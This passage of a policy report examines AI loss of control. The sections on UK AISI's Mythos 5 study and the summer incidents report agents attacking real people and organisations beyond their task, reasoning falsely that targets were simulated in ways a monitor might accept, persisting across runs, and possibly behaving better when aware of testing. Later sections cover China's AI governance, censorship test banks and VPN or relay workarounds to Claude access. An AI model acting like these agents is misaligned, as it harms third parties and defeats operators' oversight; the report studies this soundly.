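The set-up explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why they attacked them. UK AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. And if false beliefs about the test fully explained the attacks, an agent would stop once it had the facts.

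Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at UK AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They returned to the point at which Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue its task in a simulation with no internet connection, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

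After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the task it still attacked, in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models in the comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that it would hurt real people. (The size of this gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all of them Anthropic's.)

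This is strong evidence that Mythos 5 was not simply misinformed. In many runs it wrote that its targets were simulated and gave bad reasons for thinking so. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and worry that a monitor reading the model's explanation might accept it.

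This experiment was a simulation, so a model that wrote that nobody would get hurt was correct. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it recognised the simulation too often. But in July, Mythos 5 also called its targets simulated when they were real people. An operator can't rely on a model to behave well outside tests if the model can't tell when it is outside one.

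Newer models do better, and Opus 5.5 did not attack in this experiment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may account for part of it. The difference matters to a regulator because only better training would make a model safer in ordinary use.

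### From a summer of incidents to a lasting loss of control

The incidents show that current agents can act against their operators' wishes for days or weeks without the operators noticing. Whether the agents had goals of their own is of limited importance, because stealing a hospital's records does the same harm even if the agent was only trying to pass an exam. On a literal reading of the EU's wording, OpenAI lost the ability to "reliably direct" its models for part of the summer.

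There is much less evidence of lasting loss of control. Once OpenAI and UK AISI understood what was happening, they stopped the runs. Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. The published accounts don't suggest damage near Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold for bounded loss of control. The most relevant warning sign is that behaviour continued after the agent that began it was gone. OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it, and in the British test one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Ending a single run would not have stopped the behaviour in either case. But no agent faced a determined attempt to shut all of them down, so the incidents can't show whether one could survive it.

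No one can convert these figures into a rate for ordinary use, because the agents faced very hard tasks with many of the usual safeguards off. When OpenAI later repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic's 6 runs in 141,006 also can't be compared with UK AISI's 10 in 122, because UK AISI's agents had internet access by design and almost all of its incidents involved a single model.

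The evidence is even weaker on whether the danger depends on a model's country of origin. UK AISI's published cheating figures cover only American models, and Järviniemi and colleagues name only American models, so neither study can show whether Chinese models behave better or worse. The Kimi K3 case is one firm's test, and the model's behaviour in it was milder than what the American models did. The record also depends on who looks for incidents and who publishes them. Anthropic's incidents came to light because the company searched its files, and a developer that never searched would appear to have none. For Britain, American models such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are also foreign, and the government's most direct evidence of agents acting out of bounds concerns models from the United States, its closest ally.

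Anyone can download Kimi K3, which sets it apart from the American models. Those were either unreleased or running with reduced safeguards. Singer's more persuasive point is that Frontier tested the same version of Kimi K3 that the public gets.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that some of the most severe risks may appear while a developer is using a model internally. Apollo proposes placing outside testers within the company, with the same access as employees. A regulator would find this hard to arrange even with a domestic developer, and will usually be able to test only the finished product if the developer is in a rival country.

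## How does the Chinese government understand the risk?

In September 2024, Chinese officials described the risk of AI taking control from people in a technical document, almost two years before agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. The idea has since appeared in guidelines for developers and a speech by President Xi Jinping. When officials write about foreign models, however, they worry mostly about what hostile people will do with them.

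### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The idea of AI loss of control entered official Chinese guidance with the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) from TC260, a committee under the CAC that writes many of China's technical standards for AI. The framework lists among its ethical risks that AI will acquire outside resources by itself, replicate, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". The Chinese wording is more tentative than this English version. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, renders it as a future that "could not be ruled out".

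In 2024 TC260 had few plans for dealing with a power-seeking AI. Its framework lists two remedies for the ethical risks as a group. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other is to give AI systems in key sectors, such as government and critical infrastructure, effective emergency controls. Only the emergency controls would help against a power-seeking AI, and they would not cover systems outside those sectors.

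The framework's passage on AI seizing control does not distinguish between Chinese and foreign systems. TC260 addresses rivalry between countries elsewhere in the framework, where it names export restrictions by "certain countries" as a threat to China's supply of chips and software. It also lists AI-made propaganda that interferes in other countries' affairs as a separate risk.

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China guided the work and the national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT, organised the drafting, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Contributors included leading research laboratories and universities, as well as Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How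 China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. The preface describes AI as having advanced "beyond expectation", according to Jiang (2025) in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, published by the state newspaper China Daily.

The drafters kept the scenario of AI competing with humans for control and added that a sudden leap in AI's intelligence might come first. Such a leap makes the danger harder to plan for because there may be no warning signs. They also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". A new appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and states that humans should "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations, the drafters suggest "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut a system off when something goes badly wrong.

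Chinese experts close to the process took these additions seriously. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had changed from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, interprets the new principle as a safeguard against runaway AI that could threaten human survival.

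The remedies suit a closed model much better than an open-weight one, because a developer's one-click stop can't shut down downloaded copies. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. They find its response unsatisfying because it proposes only better assessment of how security flaws spread from one model to others built on it.

The Chinese word for loss of control, 失控, covers much more than AI escaping. Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms, finds no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. In general use, the word can mean that something no longer works as intended or that people can no longer manage it. TC260 also uses it loosely. Version 1.0 of its framework includes systems that fail because of misuse or an outside attack. Version 2.0 has an entry on loss of control over knowledge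 of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, where the danger is that a chatbot could help a terrorist. An official who promises to prevent 失控 could mean any of these.

### Three factors and five levels

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework introduces five risk levels for AI systems, based on where a system works, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

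If a village clinic used a model to tell patients its opening hours and a province used the same model to allocate ambulances, the intelligence factor would be the same, but the setting and scale would give the province's use a higher grade. The scheme is only an outline, and Sheehan and Singer call it "a bit bureaucratic". The drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it, and ten days after the release TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard.

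This kind of grading suits the dangers of everyday use better than loss of control. The unreleased OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had no customers and no application. It would presumably have scored high on intelligence and low on the other two factors, so its grade would have depended on how the assessor weighed the three. In Version 1.0, TC260 proposed that the authorities register systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity and require safeguards from the research stage onwards, which would catch such a model more reliably.

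### From guidance to rules

Neither version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's voluntary AI risk management framework in the United States, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They point out that TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry out version 1.0 only four months after its release. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

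TC260 continued this work in January 2026 with a draft guide to the safe use of AI, *网络安全标准实践指南* (2026). Its drafters include data centres belonging to the health, education and emergency management authorities, two large state banks, Alibaba's cloud business and Huawei. These organisations will have to apply such guidance, so the CAC seems to want it to do more than make a good impression abroad.

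The CAC and other bodies went further in May 2026 with joint guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines tell developers to get better at spotting misbehaviour by agents, stepping in to block it and recovering afterwards. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, and state that users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

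These duties address real weaknesses. Better discovery and blocking would have helped OpenAI, which took about two months to stop its agents after staff first saw them using the message board. The user's final say is a more limited protection. It would help with an assistant that asks before it deletes a database, but in the British tests agents took unsanctioned actions against real people without consulting anyone, so users had no chance to veto them.

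Chinese law has less to do with loss of control. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, includes its first article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting research, data and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision (Zou, 2026, *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*). It does not require developers to ensure that their models can be stopped. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators whose neglect of their security duties has especially serious consequences. A company whose AI agent caused a major breach might fall under that provision, regardless of the agent's goal.

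On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on how judges should handle disputes about AI. Under the opinion, liability generally depends on fault, and judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was. This gives courts a way to deal with an agent that acts on its own, but only after it has caused harm. The cases Zou discusses involve faked faces and voices and defamatory text.

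China has no comprehensive AI law yet. Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that the government was speeding up research into one. Current standards let developers commission outside safety assessments, but the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China's system for evaluating the risks of frontier models lagged behind the American one.

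### Xi Jinping in Shanghai

On 17 July 2026, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech that raised human control of AI to the highest political level. Xi (2026), in *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话*, called on countries to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Near the end, he added that the faster the technology advances, the more promptly countries must improve measures to prevent loss of control (失控).

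The timing shows that Xi was not reacting to the summer's most serious incident, a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed only the day before his speech. OpenAI did not trace the break-in to its own agents until three days after the speech. Xi's wording is closer to that of the 2025 framework.

Human control was a small part of the speech. The first of Xi's four points was about driving innovation through open source and cooperation. In the second, he warned about misuse and then called for human control. He immediately added that countries should jointly oppose stretching the concept of national security in AI and putting one country's security above another's. *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua, connects this objection with technical barriers and the politicisation of scientific cooperation. Xi thus accepted that AI might escape control while objecting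 to the kind of security argument that Washington uses against Chinese technology.

Xinhua also says that making AI safe and controllable does not mean shackling its development. To show China's progress, it cites the amended Cybersecurity Law, rules on synthetic media and generative AI, and ethical standards. Apart from the law's general language, these have little to do with an AI that seeks power. The commentary applies Xi's phrase to almost everything China does to regulate AI, so it is hard to tell how much of this regulation is meant to prevent an AI from escaping.

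### Chen Yixin and the American models

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, runs China's main civilian intelligence agency. On 13 September 2026 Chen published an article on AI risks in the CAC's journal, *China Cyberspace*. Chen cited two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI was making it much easier to find software flaws and develop malware, and saw a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure. Stan (2026) notes in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* that the article gives no example of an attack.

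JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduces Chen's account of six risks in Chinese. The table sorts them by the cause of the harm.

| Risk | What Chen describes | Who or what causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Deepfakes and automated accounts that spread rumours and stir up hostility | "Hostile forces" using AI |
| Cyberattack and defence | Models that find flaws in bulk and link them into attacks | Countries and organisations that have such models |
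| Espionage and leaks | Spies mining data, and Chinese users entering sensitive information into foreign AI products | Foreign agencies and careless users |
| Unequal development | Trade blacklists, technology controls and closed systems | Governments with a lead in AI |
| Social governance | Opaque or biased algorithms and unclear responsibility for automated decisions | Flawed systems and outdated rules |
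| Warfare | AI in intelligence and targeting, as in the war between the US, Israel and Iran | Armed forces |

The fear is that the two American models will be put to hostile use. Chen expects cyber conflict to become fully automatic, with AI fighting AI, but in this account countries and organisations control the weapons. The word 失控 (loss of control) does not appear in the six risks. The closest is the fifth, which concerns bias, accountability and laws that can't keep up.

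The date makes this more significant, because by mid-September OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had attacked real organisations without instructions to do so. A Chinese official could have cited these attacks to portray American models as out of control, but Chen's six risks don't mention them. Even when discussing agents, Chen warns that outsiders could remotely seize the device permissions of "Lobster" (龙虾), an open-source agent tool that became popular in China in early 2026, and that the tool could leak users' data.

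Chen's job is to look for foreign enemies, so the article may reflect the security ministry's views more than those of the government as a whole. Still, it is the clearest official Chinese statement cited here about particular foreign models. The concerns it raises are misuse, data leaks and dependence on technology that other countries can withhold. It is also in some tension with Xi's objection, two months earlier, to stretching the concept of national security.

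### Roadmap or diplomacy?

Some of the official language suggests that China may write about loss of control mainly for foreign readers. The stated aims of version 1.0 were to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments. Both versions came with official English translations. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), an English-language article in the state-run Science and Technology Daily, presents version 2.0 as a guide for the world. Geopolitechs also sees a shift from a domestic focus towards an international presence, because version 2.0 calls for work on global rules through the United Nations, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

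Sheehan and Singer accept that the framework has a diplomatic use but think its main readers are Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. The CAC released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations General Assembly met. China used the UN meetings to present a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. Sheehan and Singer also stress that version 1.0 led to Chinese standards within months.

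Events since then support their reading. The agent guidelines impose tasks on developers in China, which a document written for show would not need to do. China now also has a separate body for its diplomacy, the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, whose creation Xi celebrated in the July speech. Geopolitechs had expected this division, with the CAC keeping to domestic regulation and the new organisation representing China abroad.

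Geopolitechs also suggests a bureaucratic motive. After issuing its rules on generative AI, the CAC did not rush to make more binding law, and updating the framework kept it influential in the meantime. This would explain why the list of dangers grew faster than the list of legal duties. Officials could have this motive and still be sincerely concerned about loss of control.

Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The rhetoric has since become more balanced. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a People's Daily article of 1 December, calls safety and controllability an increasingly important precondition for the high-quality development of AI, though it still justifies safety as a means to development. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), from the state research institute CAICT, similarly describes a "safety core" inside a "development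 flywheel".

Their judgement about practice still looks right. The government wants AI throughout the economy, and its most specific measures against loss of control are guidelines. If the CAC held back a leading Chinese model because its developer could not show that people could stop it, that would be better evidence of change than another speech.

### Whose control?

Sheehan and Singer describe a fear in Beijing that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". Losing human control would plainly mean losing party control, because the Communist Party can give orders to China's companies and regulators but not to an AI system that nobody can direct. An American president would have the same problem with an American system.

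The texts only partly support the stronger claim that officials mean the party's control when they say "human control." Xi has linked control of AI to the interests of the state. People's Daily's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026) quotes him as saying that work on AI's potential risks should protect the people's interests and national security. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) shows that Chen's article opens with another of Xi's instructions, to keep a firm hold on the initiative in developing and governing AI. But the agent guidelines give the user the final say. TC260 lists threats to "ideological security" under harmful content, separately from AI seizing power, and Chen discusses political security without suggesting that AI itself has escaped anyone's control.

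The party can lose control of an AI system that people still control. For example, a chatbot might obey its user, stop when told to and answer questions about the party's history frankly. Another might repeat the party line but copy itself to another server to avoid being shut down, escaping both human and party control. China's binding rules cover the first case much better than the second because, as Sheehan and Singer observe, their main purpose so far has been to control politically sensitive content. For the second, China relies mostly on a voluntary framework and the new guidelines on agents.

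## How does China control what AI models say, and which foreign models does it allow?

Companies that offer chatbots to the public in China must check the models' answers for banned content and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Foreign services must follow the same rules, and the authorities can block those that don't. Models such as Anthropic's Claude are therefore not legally available to the mainland public. Anthropic also refuses to serve the country, though many Chinese programmers use Claude anyway.

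### The Interim Measures

The main rules are in the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values", an official list of principles that the Communist Party promotes. It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or break up the country, harms national security or the nation's image, or promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or obscenity. It also bans "fake and harmful information".

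Article 4 also includes duties that are common elsewhere, such as preventing discrimination, protecting privacy and making answers more accurate. These can conflict with the political duties. For example, an accurate answer about a past famine might harm the nation's image, and the article does not specify which duty comes first.

Article 9 makes a provider responsible for its model's output as the producer of that content. If the provider discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, keep records of the violations and report them. Companies thus have a reason to block anything doubtful, since the Measures penalise illegal answers but not refusals.

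Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define this phrase. A general chatbot that can discuss politics with millions of people clearly fits, while an app that only turns sketches into floor plans might not.

Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, whether the model is Chinese or foreign. These Measures would not apply to a Chinese freight company that downloaded one of OpenAI's open-weight models to help its clerks draft emails. They would apply if the company put the same model on its website to answer customers.

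Under Article 20, if a service from abroad does not comply with Chinese law, the CAC notifies the relevant authorities, which take "technical measures and other necessary measures". The CAC can therefore have a service cut off even if its provider has no office in China to inspect or fine. The article does not ban foreign models as such.

### Filing and registration

A company that offers its own model to the public files the service nationally with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). A company whose app calls an already filed model, for example through an API, registers the app with a local branch of the CAC. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps already online must display the name and number of the filed or registered service they use.

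MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports totals of 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025. Filings had risen by two-thirds in ten months and registrations had more than doubled, so the process is not stopping new services. However, the CAC's totals count only completed procedures, so they don't show how many applicants failed or gave up.

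### What the standard tests

A technical standard sets out what a provider should check before filing. The first version was TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260, 2024). Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei helped draft it.

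Both versions list 31 risks. Eight concern the content that Article 4 bans, such as subversion and separatism, and nine concern discrimination. The other 14 cover commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The checks begin with the training data. Before collecting text from a website or dataset, the developer examines a random sample and must exclude the entire source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy information". The developer checks the data again after collecting it. The standard allows foreign data in a "reasonable" combination with domestic data but gives no ratio. An earlier version, TC260-003, also banned training on any information that China blocks, but the current version omits that clause.

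The developer then filters what is left, using keywords, software classifiers and human spot checks. The standard does not publish any keywords, but the developer's list should have at least 10,000 entries, with at least 200 for each of the eight risks from Article 4 and 100 for each kind of discrimination, and the developer should update it weekly. The category minimums add up to only 2,500 entries, so developers have to decide how to fill most of the list.

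After training a model, the developer tests it with three banks of questions. The first has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks in every language the service supports, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must contain none of these risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model must refuse, such as requests for separatist propaganda. The third has at least 500 that it must not refuse, including questions about China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs".

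Because of this last bank, a chatbot that refused to answer whenever a user mentioned Chinese politics would fail, so the developer has to train it to discuss the subject acceptably. Researchers who measure censorship only by counting refusals will miss part of its effect, because the rules also reward approved answers.

| Check in GB/T 45654-2025 | Sample | Pass mark | Where the pass mark appears |
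|---|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before and after collection | Random, no fixed size | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy | Main text |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean | Reference appendix |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% clean | Reference appendix |
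| Answers to risky questions | At least 1,000 questions checked by people, and 1,000 by software | At least 90% clean | Main text |
| Questions the model must refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused | Reference appendix |
| Questions the model must not refuse | At least 300 | No more than 5% refused | Reference appendix |

### A worked example

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai tests its chatbot on 300 prohibited questions and 300 permitted ones from the refusal banks. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the prohibited questions (285) and may refuse at most 5% of the permitted ones (15).

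In the first test, the model refuses 290 prohibited questions and 22 permitted ones, and fails because it refused too many permitted ones. The developers loosen its training and test it again. It now refuses 283 prohibited questions and 12 permitted ones, and fails because it answered too many prohibited ones. The developers have to teach it to tell the two kinds of question apart, which is harder than making it more or less cautious overall.

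Chance also affects whether a chatbot passes. If it would refuse 95% of all prohibited questions, it would reach the 285 refusals needed on a random draw of 300 only about 57% of the time. If it would refuse 97%, it would pass about 98% of the time. A developer who wants to be confident of passing therefore has to aim for a refusal rate well above the official minimum on this question bank and well below the official maximum on the other.

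The refusal figures were requirements in TC260-003, but the current standard puts them in an appendix marked "for Reference". Its main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others. The standard is also a recommended national standard, as "GB/T" indicates, rather than a mandatory one. But its introduction links it to filing and registration, so most developers probably still treat 285 as the target. CSET's translators question how enforceable the stricter parts are, given fierce competition among Chinese AI companies.

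The developer also has a lot of influence over the result. Under TC260-003, a company could assess itself or hire somebody else, and senior managers had to sign the report on a self-assessment. A company that writes its own question banks can fill them with blatantly prohibited questions and bland permitted ones. Its chatbot can then score well by handling obvious cases, even if it would mishandle the ambiguous questions that real users ask.

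### How the rules exclude foreign models

TC260-003 required any service built on another company's model to use one that the developer had filed with the authorities, so a chatbot built on an unfiled American model could not comply. The current standard has no such clause, but the registration system still favours filed models. A start-up that builds on Alibaba's Qwen, a filed Chinese model, can use the local procedure. If it built on Meta's open-weight Llama instead, it would apparently have to file nationally and take responsibility for the model's answers itself, unless someone had already filed Llama. The Interim Measures also require models to come from "lawful sources" but do not define the phrase.

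The Great Firewall, the state's system for blocking foreign websites, is the main barrier to AI services that run abroad. Users can get round it with a VPN, which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, admits to using Claude in mainland China through a VPN connection to Singapore.

Anthropic is also trying to keep Chinese users out. Qian writes that an account requires a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address. In September 2025 Anthropic also barred any organisation, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by companies headquartered in unsupported regions such as China. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government identity document and a live selfie. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that the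 company has also worked to detect and disrupt the networks that relay requests from China to its servers.

Both the Chinese government and Anthropic restrict Chinese users' access to Claude, but Qian thinks Anthropic is more serious about enforcement. In Qian's view, the Chinese government is not especially motivated at present to stop developers from using advanced American models.

### The grey market in Claude

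Qian's research from May 2026 describes an open trade on the shopping site Taobao, the code-sharing site GitHub and the messaging app Telegram. The sellers run "transfer stations" (中转站), which are servers outside China. The user changes one address in their software so that requests go to a transfer station, which forwards them to Anthropic from an account that looks legitimate and sends back the answer. The user pays in yuan with WeChat or Alipay and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign credit card.

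The usual price is one yuan for what Anthropic sells for a dollar, and some sellers charge a tenth of the official price or less. Qian explains the discounts in three ways:

- **Cheap accounts.** Sellers open accounts in bulk to collect free credit, split a $200 monthly subscription among many users, or buy accounts that somebody has paid for with stolen cards.
- **Substituted models.** A seller can pass requests to a weaker model and label the answers as Claude's. Researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity centre, audited 17 such services and found widespread swapping. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test on which the official service scored about 84%.
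- **Users' data.** The seller's server handles every prompt and answer, including code from real engineering projects, which other developers could use to train models. Some Chinese developers report that sellers profit mainly from these records, but Qian found no proof that sellers systematically collect and sell them.

Model swapping can give customers a model shaped by the Chinese rules they were trying to avoid. Qian notes that in the worst case the substitute is Qwen or GLM, both Chinese models. A customer who wanted an American model's answer to a question about Chinese history could instead get one from a model trained to pass China's content tests.

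Transfer stations are illegal in China because they offer an AI service without an assessment or filing. Most go unpunished, as do some other small businesses that skip registration, but the risk grows with the size of the business. The CAC can act on a large scale when it chooses to. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first phase of a 2026 campaign against abuses of AI, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. Those totals don't show how many of the products, if any, resold foreign models.

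China's Ministry of State Security has warned people about buying American AI through intermediaries. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* lists the ministry's concerns as poor encryption, substituted models, sellers that keep users' data, and possible back doors for espionage. TechRadar calls this a crackdown, but it describes a warning to users rather than a ban. Qian's findings support the ministry's concern about substitution and show that sellers can keep users' data.

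Officials have a practical reason to tolerate the trade. Academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code. Cutting off their access would slow their work and do little for political control, since a programmer debugging software in private reaches far fewer people than a public chatbot. Tolerating the trade would also fit the Interim Measures, which concentrate on services for the public and exempt private use.

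### Apple's Chinese model

Foreign companies can offer AI in China if they satisfy the regulator. On 15 July 2026 the CAC published its first list of approved AI services for smartphones. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) reports that the seven services were Apple Intelligence, Samsung's Galaxy AI and those of five Chinese manufacturers.

This did not bring Apple's usual foreign models into China. Tate (2026) reported in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* that Apple would work with the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba. By mid-October the authorities had cleared Alibaba's models for Apple Intelligence, but Apple had not yet released the service, according to Tate's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (2026). In November Apple's filing was extended to tablets and laptops, according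 to a headline carried with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026) reported that the launch was due in December.

In China, Apple supplies the device and the Apple Intelligence service, while a Chinese company supplies the model that the service runs on.

GB/T 45654-2025 applies content rules to models that run on the phone itself, even when the user disconnects it from the internet. The phone must have its own software for checking the model's answers against a list of keywords, and must keep safety logs. When it reconnects, it must receive updates to the keyword list. It must also allow the logs to be either uploaded while online or exported on the phone itself.

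### Does the censorship stay in downloaded weights?

Developers can restrict a chatbot's political answers, as with other safeguards, by training the model or by adding a separate filter. Only the restrictions from training are part of the weights that people download.

The standard encourages developers to train censorship into the model as well as filter its answers. Its 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before any other processing, so a developer can't meet it just by filtering the answers of an uncensored model. The standard also recommends using the test questions to improve the model and then testing it again. Companies such as DeepSeek that run a public chatbot and also publish their models' weights have little reason to train a separate, uncensored version for export.

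Webster (2026) likewise writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese models have "some degree of political discipline" in their weights at release, but gives no measurements. This explanation is consistent with the answers about Uyghur detention camps that Albergotti reported from a DeepSeek model and a smaller model distilled from it.

One question put to two models can't show how often this happens or whether a model is franker in English than in Chinese. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same large set of questions in both languages, through the official app and with the downloaded weights, and compare the answers with those of models from other countries. They would also have to score the content of the answers, because a model that passes the Chinese tests will answer many political questions. CAISI has tested Chinese models for political narratives,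 which is closer to this than counting refusals.

Webster argues that Chinese officials can tolerate open weights because someone who removes the restrictions from a downloaded model still has to reach an audience. The main online platforms verify their users' identity and monitor what they post, and the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. On this argument, the state's control of information depends on the whole network, so a single uncensored model does not threaten it much.

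### Information control and loss of control

The content rules once referred to loss of control without using the term. TC260-003 advised providers to pay attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, but it set no test or pass mark for this. The current standard omits the advice, and none of the 31 risks it lists covers such behaviour. TC260 now addresses loss of control in the voluntary Framework 2.0.

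The tests would be a poor measure of loss-of-control risk because they examine only what a model says in reply to questions. An agent can give good answers and still act badly, as Mythos 5 did in UK AISI's simulation. A Chinese model with the same fault could refuse all 300 prohibited questions.

The pass marks are also too lenient for testing for loss of control. When a chatbot gives 15 forbidden answers in a test of 300, the developer can improve the filter and a censor can delete what gets through. But if an agent copied itself to outside servers in 15 of 300 attempts to shut it down, the developer might never find all the copies.

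The exemption in Article 2 leaves another gap. A Chinese company developing a research model for its own use, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, would not have to file the model under the Interim Measures until it offered a service to the public.

Some parts of the system would still help people keep control of an AI service. GB/T 45654-2025 requires developers to check their models for back doors, prepare emergency measures, set up a process for reassessing a model after major updates, and watch for malicious instructions in user input, which could reduce agent hijacking. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their models and training data to inspectors. Officials also know from the filing who runs a service, so they could order the company to suspend a public chatbot that began to cause damage.

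These powers apply to Chinese services and would work much less well on foreign ones. Blocking an American chatbot makes it harder for people in China to use, but the model keeps running abroad. If an agent based on that model escaped its developer's control and attacked Chinese computers, the lack of a Chinese filing would make no difference. Excluding foreign models therefore helps China control information much more than it protects the country from an AI that nobody can stop.

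## What does the United States require of its own developers?

If an American model escaped its developer's control, the US government would be better placed than any other government to respond, because it can give the developer orders. Yet at the end of 2026, no federal law requires AI developers to show that people can stop their models, or to report cases where people couldn't stop them. Federal policy is mainly a voluntary review before release and promises that six companies signed in September. The binding duties come from California and, from 1 January 2027, New York.

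### The June executive order

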